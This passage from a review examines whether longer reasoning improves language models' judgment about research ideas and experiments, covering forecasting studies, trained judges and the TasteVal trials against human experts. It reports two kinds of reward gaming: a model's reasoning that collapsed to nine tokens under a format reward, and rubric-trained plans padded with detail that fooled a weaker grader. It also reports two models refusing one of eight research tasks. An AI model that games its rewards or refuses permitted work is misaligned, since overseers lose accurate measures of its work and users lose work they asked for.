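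Without the records, the correlation rose by 0.04, which is less than the standard error of roughly 0.05 for a correlation based on 160 changes, although testing the same changes at both efforts makes the comparison more precise. If the gains follow a bell curve, a rank correlation can be converted into the unit used for Bansal's results, the share of the best idea's gain that the model's favourite idea would achieve. For Opus 5, that share would be 63% at low effort. Maximum effort would raise it by 4 points to 67%, while providing the records at low effort would raise it by 27 points to 90%.

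The records improved forecasts at every effort level but left little difference between low and high effort. If longer reasoning helped once a model had the relevant knowledge, effort should have mattered more with the records than without. A rank correlation of 0.9 leaves little room to improve, which could hide a benefit, but the forecasts were still imprecise about the size of the improvement. With the records, Opus 5 at high effort missed the actual improvement by 0.020 on average, while repeated runs of the unchanged recipe varied by about 0.005.

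Effort helped Opus 5.5 more in Bansal's test than it helped Opus 5 here, and the reason is unclear. The models, experiments and measures all differ. In a rank correlation, a correct forecast of a huge gain counts no more than a correct forecast of a modest one, so a model that reasoned its way to a few cases like the pizza column would gain little. Wang and colleagues also compared effort levels in only one setting, and the result could differ in the others.

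#### Looking up similar experiments

Records of past experiments can supply much of the forecast on their own. A crude statistical method finds the past experiments most similar to a proposed change and predicts their median gain. In the setting where Wang and colleagues varied effort, this method reached a rank correlation of 0.78, well above Opus 5 at maximum effort without records.

The lookup method does worse when the records come from other settings. Wang and colleagues had it forecast experiments in one setting from records of four others, and its average rank correlation fell to 0.36. Opus 5 reached 0.63 with no records and 0.73 with those records. In one case, the proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings, so the lookup predicted an improvement of 0.018. But the recipe in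 the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made the score worse by 0.036. Opus 5, with no records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035. To predict this correctly, a forecaster has to work out how the change fits the existing recipe. Wang and colleagues did not vary effort in this part of the work, where longer reasoning seems most likely to help.

They also compared 13 models in the setting where they varied effort. Without records, the rank correlations ran from −0.36 for the weakest model, which tended to rank the ideas in reverse order, to 0.62 for Opus 5. With records, they ran from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without. In a simulated eight-round project where the forecaster chose three experiments per round, starting with records from the same setting improved the best result by 15.8%.

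Records of this kind are scarce and expensive, whereas more reasoning is available immediately and costs little compared with a training run. Wang and colleagues estimate that having Opus 5 score 16 candidate changes at high effort costs about $6.30, while a typical experiment in their collection costs about $127. Even if more effort quadrupled the forecasting cost, it would add only about $19. Under the bell-curve model, a few points of extra gain per experiment could easily justify that expense.

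#### Training on the records

Another way to give a model such records is to train it on them. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on almost 500,000 programs and their actual output, including crashes. The model's first token predicts whether and how the program will crash, so it does no written reasoning beforehand. It matched the real output of 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models prompted without such training. For programs that report a validation score, it came within 5% of the actual score 78.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the larger model.

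The result is less impressive because the new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs. Copying the score of the most similar training program came within 5% for 55.6% of them. The comparison is also between different models, not different effort levels. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast experiments with access to earlier results, but used the same reasoning settings as in their main trials.

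### Small trial runs before the choice

Instead of reasoning longer, an agent that can run code can first test each idea on a small scale. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in an agent that worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one processor for each. At every step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and chose one to run. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The score rose to 0.711 when a model read the candidates and the earlier results and reasoned about which candidate looked most promising, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing.

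An agent that could run all 15 candidates without the runs counting against its 24 hours, and keep the one with the best validation score, would have reached 0.748. Reasoning alone closed about 42% of the gap between a random choice and that score, and pilot experiments closed about 70%. The model's choices improved when some of the computing time went into gathering new evidence, but the comparison doesn't vary how long the model reasons. The pilots used part of the 24 hours and delayed the agent's progress, so the version that only reasoned was ahead for the first part of the run.

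## Training experiments on judgment with and without written reasoning

Pilot experiments improve an agent's choices by giving it new evidence. Training can also add to what a model knows, and it allows a test that varying the reasoning effort does not. Researchers can train one model to write out its reasoning before judging an idea and another to answer directly. The first should do better if good judgment needs an argument. But if judging ideas is a skill of recognition, like the nurses' sense that a baby has an infection, a model could learn it from examples of ideas that worked and give its verdict in one word.

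### Learning from the results of past ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from papers at the main AI conferences. The same paper compared both methods in a pair on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the method that did better on more of them. A model reads a summary of each method, without results, and predicts the winner. The training set has 6,000 pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes an idea published after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

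The task is hard for people too. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and had five of them judge each of 45 test pairs on topics they knew, spending about nine minutes per judgment. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, slightly below chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards by their score on the same pairs, would have raised the total to just 27. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 29. With 45 pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so its lead over the experts is uncertain.

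Off-the-shelf models did badly on the full test set. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with a search tool for older papers, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe this as random guessing, which is a little harsh given their scoring. Because models often favour whichever idea comes first, each model judged every pair in both orders, and a prediction counted as correct only if both answers were right. Under this rule, flipping a coin for each answer scores 25%, always picking the first idea scores zero, and choosing an idea at random but keeping that choice in both orders scores 50%.

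We can convert such a score into ordinary accuracy by adding half the percentage of pairs on which the answer changes with the order. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 10% of the pairs, its 51.9% would become about 57%. That is still poor, and o3's training in long reasoning didn't help much.

Training GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 past results to answer with only the winner's label raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. Wen and colleagues also tried training it to reason first. They had GPT-4.1 write several chains of thought for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong answer, and trained it on one of the rest. Its accuracy was then lower than with no training, at 48.0% when they chose the chain at random and 47.8% when a model chose it.

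Wen and colleagues suspect that the surviving chains of thought were often unsound, since bad reasoning about two ideas often reaches the right answer by luck. The examples probably also give the model far less practice at connecting ideas with results, because GPT-4.1 would have written nearly all of the text anyway and the result of the experiment only determines which argument is kept.

This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could not learn to judge ideas by imitating its own arguments. It is weaker evidence against written reasoning in general, because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and the experiment used no reinforcement learning.

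Knowledge of relevant work made a clear difference. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same pairs, it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Its training data end in September 2021 and so omit much of that work, though it is also a weaker model. On 600 of the test pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without the search tool and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. It scored 38.8% with abstracts alone, because the abstracts biased it towards older ideas.

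### Direct answers against trained reasoning

Mule and colleagues compared direct answers with trained reasoning more thoroughly, using the leaderboard pairs described earlier and the same both-orders rule. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,619 pairs and tested it on the other 869. One version learned to give only the label. Others learned to reason first through reinforcement learning, using either the DAPO or Dr. GRPO algorithm, with a reward for picking the winner. Before reinforcement learning, the model was usually shown some written examples of reasoning.

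They also ran GPT-5, without any such training, at three levels of effort. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right in both orders. The "new fields" column covers 705 pairs from subjects outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecules' properties, with results reported in 2024 or later. The last column uses test pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied.

| Model | NLP pairs | New fields | Wen's pairs |
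|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, direct answer | 20.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning on | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Trained to answer directly | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained to reason, DAPO, no examples | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Trained to reason, examples then DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Trained to reason, examples then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 57.7 | 42.8 | not run |
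| GPT-5, medium effort | 59.6 | 45.3 | not run |
| GPT-5, high effort | 61.1 | 46.0 | not run |

GPT-5 gained 3.4 points from low to high effort on the NLP pairs (30 more correct out of 869) and 3.1 points on the new fields (22 more out of 705). Chance could account for much of either gain, but the scores rose at every step in both sets, as they did for the strongest forecasters that Bansal and colleagues tested. Some of the gain may come from consistency. A model that reasons for longer could change its answer less often when the order of a pair changes, which would raise its score under this rule even if it were no better at judging which ideas work.

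Training made a much bigger difference than reasoning effort, and the small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on the NLP pairs without writing any reasoning. The small model also did better when the gap between the two ideas was larger, as a competent judge should, getting 70.9% of the closest pairs right and about 85% of the rest. GPT-5 at high effort did slightly worse on the 91 pairs with the largest gaps (56.0%) than on the closest ones (61.9%).

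Among the trained models, the one that answered directly scored four to six points higher on familiar fields than those trained to reason. On new fields, every reasoning version in the table did at least as well as the direct model. Mule and colleagues conclude that the reasoning versions learned something more robust. But their largest lead on the new fields is 3.4 points, or 24 pairs out of 705, and on Wen's pairs, one reasoning version beat the direct model by 4.1 points while another trailed it by 1.6.

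Mule and colleagues also trained a version, not shown in the table, on examples written by GPT-5, keeping only those in which GPT-5 had picked the right winner. This version still did worse than the direct one on all three sets, scoring 68.9% on the NLP pairs.

### When the written reasoning falls apart

The models' written responses make it hard to credit reasoning with the gains on unfamiliar pairs. When Mule and colleagues used DAPO without examples, the model's responses suddenly grew very long late in training and its rewards dropped. Then the responses shrank to nine tokens and the rewards recovered. The reward gave three points for a right answer and up to one more for the right format, so leaving the argument empty between the required markers did not lower the reward. After Mule and colleagues added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, the model learned to repeat three or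 four sentences before giving its answer.

This version scored 72.7% on the NLP pairs, slightly better than the versions that learned from examples first. Its accuracy didn't depend on giving a sensible argument.

The version trained with Dr. GRPO had the best scores on both unfamiliar sets, but its reasoning also decayed. It wrote less and less as training continued and often ended up giving superficial justifications, such as calling one idea better because it was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. The version trained with examples and DAPO is the only one in the table that kept writing coherent arguments. It beat the direct model on the new fields but not on Wen's pairs.

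The advantage most likely came from reinforcement learning rather than from the written reasoning. The direct model learned by imitating labels, while the others learned by trying answers and being rewarded, so the comparison changes both the training method and the use of written reasoning. A cleaner experiment would train two models by reinforcement learning on the same pairs, one to answer in a single word and the other to reason first. The collapse to nine tokens accidentally came close to providing this control.

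The one benefit of the examples of reasoning was that the DAPO version's arguments stayed readable. A researcher could use them to find out why a model prefers an idea, and might spot a mistake in them. But if the model would have given the same verdict without an explanation, a coherent one reveals little about where the verdict came from.

### Recency and memory

A model can score well on past ideas without good judgment by picking the newer one, because leaderboard scores rise over time and newer ideas usually win. In the NLP test set, the newer idea won in 55% of pairs, the older one won in 21%, and both were from the same year in 23%. A program that always picked the newer idea, and guessed consistently when the years matched, would therefore score about 67%, which is better than GPT-5 at high effort and within five points of most of the models that Mule and colleagues trained to reason.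 The descriptions left out dates, but a model could often guess which method came later from the techniques used.

The direct model relied partly on recency, since it was right on 84.9% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 69.7% of those that the older idea won. A model using recency alone would have failed nearly all the pairs that the older idea won. On pairs from the same year, where recency doesn't help, the direct model's accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 50% for a consistent guesser. The 69.7% and 65.4% results are better evidence of learned judgment than the headline figure, and they suggest a more modest skill.

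Memory is harder to rule out. Mule and colleagues don't know when Qwen3's training data end, and the model may have read many of the papers in the test set. They also split the pairs by idea, so the test ideas come from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. The model could have learned which families of methods do well on a given leaderboard. They argue that the descriptions contain no results, that a model relying on memory would need to recall thousands of specific comparisons, and that the untrained model would have done better if it could remember the winners. But training might have taught the model to use memories it couldn't use before.

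Tests on later work reduce this risk, but they are smaller. On 52 pairs in which every paper dates from 2025 or later, the coherent reasoning version got 30 right, the direct version 28 and GPT-5 at high effort 25. These differences are too small to rank the three models.

The study by Wen and colleagues guards better against memorization, because every test pair includes an idea that could not have appeared in GPT-4.1's training data. They also tested their system on unpublished projects that each took a researcher about 100 hours. The system correctly judged whether the new idea beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. This 64% accuracy agrees with the other results, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance with much confidence.

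### Reasoning without training

The *AI Research Preference Models* that Foster and colleagues built are ordinary language models with unchanged weights and a carefully written prompt. The researchers developed them on 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier runs of a research agent, leaving out near-ties. For each pair, the model had to choose the candidate whose descendants eventually reached the higher test score, which requires some foresight about what a flawed program could become. Random guessing would be right half the time.

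Selection accuracy rose steadily as Foster and colleagues gave GPT-5 a larger reasoning budget, and also rose when they showed it more of the earlier programs and their scores. At maximum effort, GPT-5 was right on 64.7% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 67.4%. Opus reached 69.4% as an arbiter that read the arguments of three different models before deciding.

The content of the arguments seems to have mattered too. Foster and colleagues searched 8,715 of them for the kinds of reason they gave. The choice was right 68.3% of the time when the argument cited measured results from earlier programs, compared with 62.4% when it didn't. It was right less often when the argument discussed the design of the network (64.7%) than when it didn't (67.3%). When an argument cited at least five different earlier scores, the choice was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% when it cited none. Some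 of this may reflect easier cases, because a pair with many relevant earlier results gives a model more evidence for choosing correctly as well as more results to cite.

This fits the idea that longer reasoning helps once the model has something to reason about. Even so, evidence helped more than argument. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5% when it could spend five minutes running pilot experiments on each choice, to 82.8% with 30 minutes, and to 84.0% with four hours.

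### Learning from journals and citations

Experimental results can teach a model which ideas work, but not which questions are worth asking. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions instead. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields, from psychology to public administration, into four tiers of prestige. A program reduced each published article to a short pitch of its question and theory, without its methods or results, and the model had to predict the journal's tier. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

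In management, the field studied most closely, four models trained to give only the tier's label scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering scored 40.3%, and its accuracy fell sharply when its reasoning pointed to one tier and its final answer named another. Eleven ready-made reasoning models averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of journal editors and board members scored 41.6% on the 89 pitches where the vote produced a clear winner.

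Gong and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on 1,520 pitches from all eight fields, with high reasoning and with reasoning switched off. It scored 31.2% with reasoning and 32.3% without, which shows no sign of a gain. The runs also differed in how the answer was obtained, since without reasoning it was taken from the probabilities that the model gave to each tier.

The four-tier format makes the ready-made models look worse than they are. Many of them barely used some tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. This shows that their grading was miscalibrated, and reasoning about a pitch can't reveal that the test contains equal numbers from each tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 at high effort was right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of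 the time without training or extended reasoning, and 84.3% after training on the tiers. This suggests that ready-made models have learned a good deal about what journals favor, and that the reasoning models have learned little more than GPT-4.1 has.

It is also unclear how much of what the trained models learned is taste rather than superficial cues, such as which topics a prestigious journal favours. Gong and colleagues argue that the models can't be relying on such cues because the untrained versions do no better than chance, but a model would learn them through training. When the researchers shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the small GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though the larger GPT-4.1's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Models trained on management pitches scored between 32.4% and 37.9% on average in the other seven fields.

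Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) had much more success with written reasoning in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They paired papers from the same field and year, then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about the titles and abstracts and pick the paper with more citations. They had 720,341 pairs, while the study of journals had 4,479 examples for management. Under the both-orders rule, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 58.1% to 77.3% and a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, with its thinking mode on and no special training, scored 81.6%.

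So reinforcement learning with a chain of thought can work where no answer key exists, given enough examples of what a community rewarded. But these results compare models before and after training and don't include a version trained to answer directly, so they can't show whether the reasoning contributed. Part of the improvement is also greater consistency. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and a score as low as 5.3% means it had switched its answer nearly every time the order of the papers changed.

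Journal tiers and citations both measure other researchers' approval. Gong and colleagues object that citations accumulate for years and depend on the journal and the author's network, so they don't reflect what anyone could see when the idea was new. Their own measure, journal tier, has a similar problem because editors accepted the articles after reading methods and results that the pitches leave out.

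### A list of criteria in place of the answer key

A research plan is too long to grade with a single label. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead used rubrics drawn from published papers. For each paper, a language model wrote the research goal and ten criteria that a good plan should meet. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model then graded the plan, and the reward was the share of criteria it met. Grading a plan with the criteria is easier than writing one without them, so a model can usefully grade later versions of itself.

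In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them. About half the criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, for instance that the method must be fully automatic. The rest describe features of the published solution, such as comparing successive versions to decide when to stop editing. A plan that stopped after a fixed number of edits might work just as well but would lose the mark for that criterion.

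Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans that a 30-billion-parameter model wrote before and after this training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons. They found its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but less clear and less feasible. Nobody carried out the plans, so the comparisons reflect only the experts' opinions.

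The study doesn't isolate the contribution of reasoning. The model's reasoning had no length limit, and only the final plan was limited to 750 words. Since these conditions were the same before and after training, the experts' preference shows the effect of training and not of longer reasoning.

Goel and colleagues also tried imitation, and it failed much as it had for Wen and colleagues. After they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on model-written summaries of the published solutions, the share of criteria its plans met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model had copied the style of the summaries, down to the opening word, and started to ignore explicit requirements in the goal. Reinforcement learning with the rubrics raised the share of criteria met to 29.7%.

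The rubric worked as a reward for only about the first 120 steps of training the 30-billion-parameter model. After that, the grader's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger outside grader, Claude Sonnet 4, started to diverge from them. The plans had begun to include superfluous detail that seems to have misled the weaker grader, which also did not detect that the plans were becoming less economical. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results.

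## Trials in which models design experiments, compared with human experts

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research have a model design an experiment, read the result and design the next one until it runs out of hardware time. These experiments are carried out, unlike the research plans that Goel and colleagues' models wrote, so the score depends on what the experiments produced rather than on how good the plans sounded.

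### One model designs, another codes

When a single agent carries out a whole project, a poor result can come from bad ideas or bad code. Jaffe and Sherburn separate these causes by dividing the work. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in ordinary language but can't run them. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 GPU and reports the measurements. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a model or a person.

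The division would fail if the Coder improved weak designs, so its instructions forbid it to fill significant gaps in a description, draw conclusions or suggest a next step. A monitoring model reads each description first and rejects any that would leave research decisions to the Coder. A second model checks the Coder's reports for advice. The first monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions per run from the human experts, mostly because they left too much out, and 0.5 from Claude Opus 5.5. Rejections use no hardware time, so they probably did little harm to the experts' scores.

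Each run ends after the processor has been busy for 40 hours or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. After each experiment the Researcher sees a score on a validation set. The official result comes from a separate test set whose scores the Researcher never sees, which limits the reward for exploiting quirks of the validation data.

The eight tasks resemble the work of an AI laboratory on a small scale. They include selecting training text, training small language models, fine-tuning existing ones, modelling people's preferences and making a model resist prompts designed to make it misbehave. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep the details secret so that no model can have read a solution. They also chose problems where the best possible score is far above what an expert reaches in 40 hours, so the tasks can measure models that outperform the experts.

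The experts were 24 people with research experience in the tasks' subjects who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. They then directed the same Coder as the models, under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This favors the experts, because a model's result is an average of six runs per task. But because the baseline uses only one person's run per task, luck can also shift it a good deal.

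Dividing the work could itself hold a model back, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. It did about as well alone as with the work divided. Working alone, it launched roughly three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often and cost about half as much ($101 per run against $190).

### Turning scores into computing time

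The compute multiplier compares how long two researchers need to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. Suppose that after 40 hours on a task, the best expert has a score of 1 and a model has 1.5. If the model first reached 1 after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model had instead finished behind, with a score the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these ratios over runs and then over tasks, so a model that is twice as fast as the expert on one task and half as fast on another gets a multiplier of 1.

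An expert's run is a poor reference for models much weaker or stronger than the expert. Every model that did worse than the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, and a model that overtook the expert would get no credit for the size of its lead. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5. They then convert the results into expert units using models that they can measure against both references. The conversion adds uncertainty because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold between tasks.

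They also report a performance multiplier, which compares only final scores. A weak submission that takes no skill counts as 0 and the expert baseline as 1. The two measures can differ a lot when progress slows late in a run, because a slightly better score can then correspond to a large saving in time. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to anyone's score, and a model is always 0.1 ahead of the expert. The model reaches the expert's final score in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its performance multiplier is only 1.1.

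### How the models compare with the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, nearly all at their highest reasoning setting. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and is the only model in the main trials whose interval lies entirely above the expert baseline. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, with intervals that extend well below 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring all participants on the other seven hardly changes their results.

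Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run on average, including the processor and all the supporting agents. An expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary. Opus 5.5's performance multiplier was 1.14, so it matched the experts' results much sooner and then finished moderately ahead of them.

The trend over time also depends on the measure. Up to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. Recent models also make better use of the end of the budget. After the 30th hour, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen submission, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

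These figures measure the level of the models' judgment, but a comparison among the older models also bears on longer reasoning. GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, had a compute multiplier of 0.06, compared with 0.07 for o1 and 0.08 for o3, both early reasoning models. The best expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40 hours. Training in long reasoning greatly improved o1's mathematics but left its experimental design at about GPT-4o's level. Models such as o1 often struggled to improve on their first working submission and mostly tried different settings for it.

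The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because it involves different models and their intervals are wide (GPT-4o's runs from 0.02 to 0.23). GPT-4o also worked in a simpler program than most models, though o1 and o3 did equally well in both in preliminary tests. The pattern is consistent with the idea that longer reasoning helps design only in models that already know enough about experiments.

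### What longer reasoning added

Jaffe and Sherburn then tested Claude Opus 5 at low, medium and max effort. They also tested it at max effort in a version they call ReAct-Super-Think, which has to keep reasoning while an experiment runs. The table compares the results with those of the best experts.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
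|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.92 | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Opus 5, medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 1.07 | 25.1 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5, max | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Opus 5, Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 1.29 | 22.9 | 3.40 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | reference | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.38 |

Opus 5's compute multiplier rose with each increase in effort. It was 2.2 times as high at max effort as at low, which took the model from well below the best experts to slightly above them. At low effort, Opus 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol at max (0.59), and at medium effort it beat Opus 4.8 at max (0.84). Changing the model can matter much more, since Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of only 0.12. But on the recent trend, a 2.2-fold gain equals about three and a half months of progress, and a laboratory can get it immediately by raising the effort setting.

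The intervals for low and max effort overlap, but both settings were tested on the same tasks, as in Bansal and colleagues' test, so an interval for the ratio between them would better show how certain the rise is. Jaffe and Sherburn report such an interval only for the last step, from max effort to Super-Think. If the ratio between low and max is about as uncertain, its interval would run from roughly 1.4 to 3.5, and the gain would be real.

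The gain from the last step is less certain. It is 1.64 times in the table, but 1.38 times in the direct comparison, which uses the same six tasks for every version. The interval for the direct comparison runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero or a slight loss. At face value, a gain of 1.38 times is worth about 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend. Super-Think cost 53% more than ordinary max effort, and it was the only version of Opus 5 that Jaffe and Sherburn couldn't statistically distinguish from Opus 5.5. It also cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, so waiting for the newer model was a cheaper way to get similar judgment.

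#### How the model's behaviour changed

Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts to see how Super-Think used the extra tokens. It commonly wrote a numerical prediction before seeing a result. It also listed the conditions under which it would abandon a running experiment, and it searched the literature much more widely.

Opus 5 cancelled about 1% of the experiments it proposed at low effort, 6% at max effort, and 15% in the Super-Think version, compared with 11% for the best experts. Cancelling a hopeless run saves computing time. If a four-hour training run is already far behind the baseline after one hour, a Researcher who has decided beforehand what "far behind" means can stop it and use the other three hours for a different idea. Without that threshold, the Researcher may let the run finish in the vague hope that it will improve.

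Cancelling experiments can't fully explain the gain, because GPT-6 Astra cancelled only 0.14 per run and still had a multiplier of 1.60. Proposing more experiments doesn't explain it either, because Opus 5 proposed slightly fewer at max effort than at medium. The most natural explanation is that longer reasoning helped the models choose or interpret each experiment better, though the transcripts provide only suggestive evidence for this.

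The wider search makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that reads more papers between experiments has more knowledge as well as more reasoning. The data-processing inequality therefore no longer limits what it can gain. FutureSim had the same ambiguity, since GPT-5.5 could search the news. Running the Super-Think version with and without internet access could separate the two effects. If the gain remained without access, it would come from reasoning alone.

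#### Whether the extra reasoning pays

The costs that Jaffe and Sherburn report roughly suggest that longer reasoning cost more than the computing it saved. If Super-Think cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, it cost about $400 per run. Ordinary max effort then cost about $260, and the extra reasoning about $140. A multiplier of 1.38 means that Super-Think needed 29 hours of processor time to reach a score that would take ordinary max effort 40 hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the 11 hours saved are worth about $27.

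On a single chip, the last step of extra reasoning costs about five times as much as the hardware it saves. It would save money overall if the same reasoning guided experiments that used more than about five chips at once, and leading laboratories run far larger experiments than that. The calculation assumes that the multiplier stays the same at larger scale and that a laboratory pays the public price for its own model's tokens, although laboratories don't pay that price. It also ignores the value of finishing sooner.

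A laboratory could instead run the whole project several times and keep the attempt with the best validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn include this method, with up to three attempts, in their cost analysis. Each additional attempt uses another 40 hours of processor time, which longer reasoning avoids, and the method depends on a validation score good enough to pick the best attempt.

The experiment counts against the idea that longer reasoning helps only where answers can be checked immediately, because nobody can check the design of an experiment by rereading it. The experiment can't distinguish between the other two hypotheses, because both predict that a strong model such as Opus 5 should gain from longer reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found that only the leading models forecast results better at higher effort. Testing for the same pattern here would require running a weaker model, such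 as Kimi K3 (0.45 with its reasoning on), at several effort settings.

### When the score is hidden

Every TasteVal task gives the Researcher a fast, reliable score to improve, which researchers at the frontier seldom have. To test how much the models depend on such a score, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote "messy" versions of four tasks. In these, the Researcher knows that a hidden score exists but not how it is calculated, and it has no validation set. For the sample task on multilingual text, this would be like asking for a good small language model without mentioning that Zulu counts as much as Mandarin.

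At max effort, Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 on the ordinary versions of the four tasks to 0.54 on the messy ones, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Hiding the score therefore cut each model's multiplier by at least half, but four tasks are too few to be sure. For Opus 5, the interval for the messy result runs from 19% to 104% of the ordinary one, so it just includes no loss. The experts whose runs set the baseline could see their scores and would presumably also have done worse on the messy versions, so the loss relative to an expert who couldn't see the score may be smaller.

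Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a stand-in for an unknown goal is much closer to what researchers mean by judgment than tuning towards a visible number. More reasoning could plausibly help with this choice, because the model has to infer what the person who set the problem cares about.

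But Jaffe and Sherburn tested each model at only one effort setting on the messy tasks. The gain from low to max effort might be larger when the model has to work out its own measure of progress, or it might shrink because the model can no longer check its reasoning. Running these tasks at low effort would be a cheap extension and would address the question more directly than anything else in TasteVal.

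### Chance results and borrowed ideas

Even the strong models have some poor experimental habits. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the best experts began by measuring run-to-run variation. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically made one change at a time and proposed about twice as many experiments.

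Without repeat runs, noise can look like improvement. Suppose a model tries 20 variations of a recipe, none of which makes any real difference, and runs each one once. The best of the 20 will on average look 1.9 standard deviations better than it really is. If the model adopts that variation as its new starting point, it may spend its next experiments building on a false result.

This mistake probably matters less in TasteVal than in real research. The Researcher submits a trained model rather than a recipe, so if a lucky seed made the model slightly better, much of that luck remains when the Coder scores it on the test set. A laboratory that uses the recipe for a training run a thousand times larger gets a new seed, and the improvement disappears. Fable 5.1's multiplier of 1.72 may therefore overstate how useful its conclusions would be to others.

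Fable 5.1 seldom repeated runs even at max effort, although longer reasoning seems well suited to correcting this, since the need for repeats follows from elementary statistics. The Super-Think version tends to predict results in advance, which helps a little because a result far from the prediction can prompt a second look, but a prediction doesn't show how much identical runs differ.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether the models had new ideas. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort each one into one of four classes. A "tuned" submission follows a known recipe with adjusted settings. A "composed" one combines published components that have not appeared together before, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component. An "invented" submission contains a component that doesn't exist in the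 literature.

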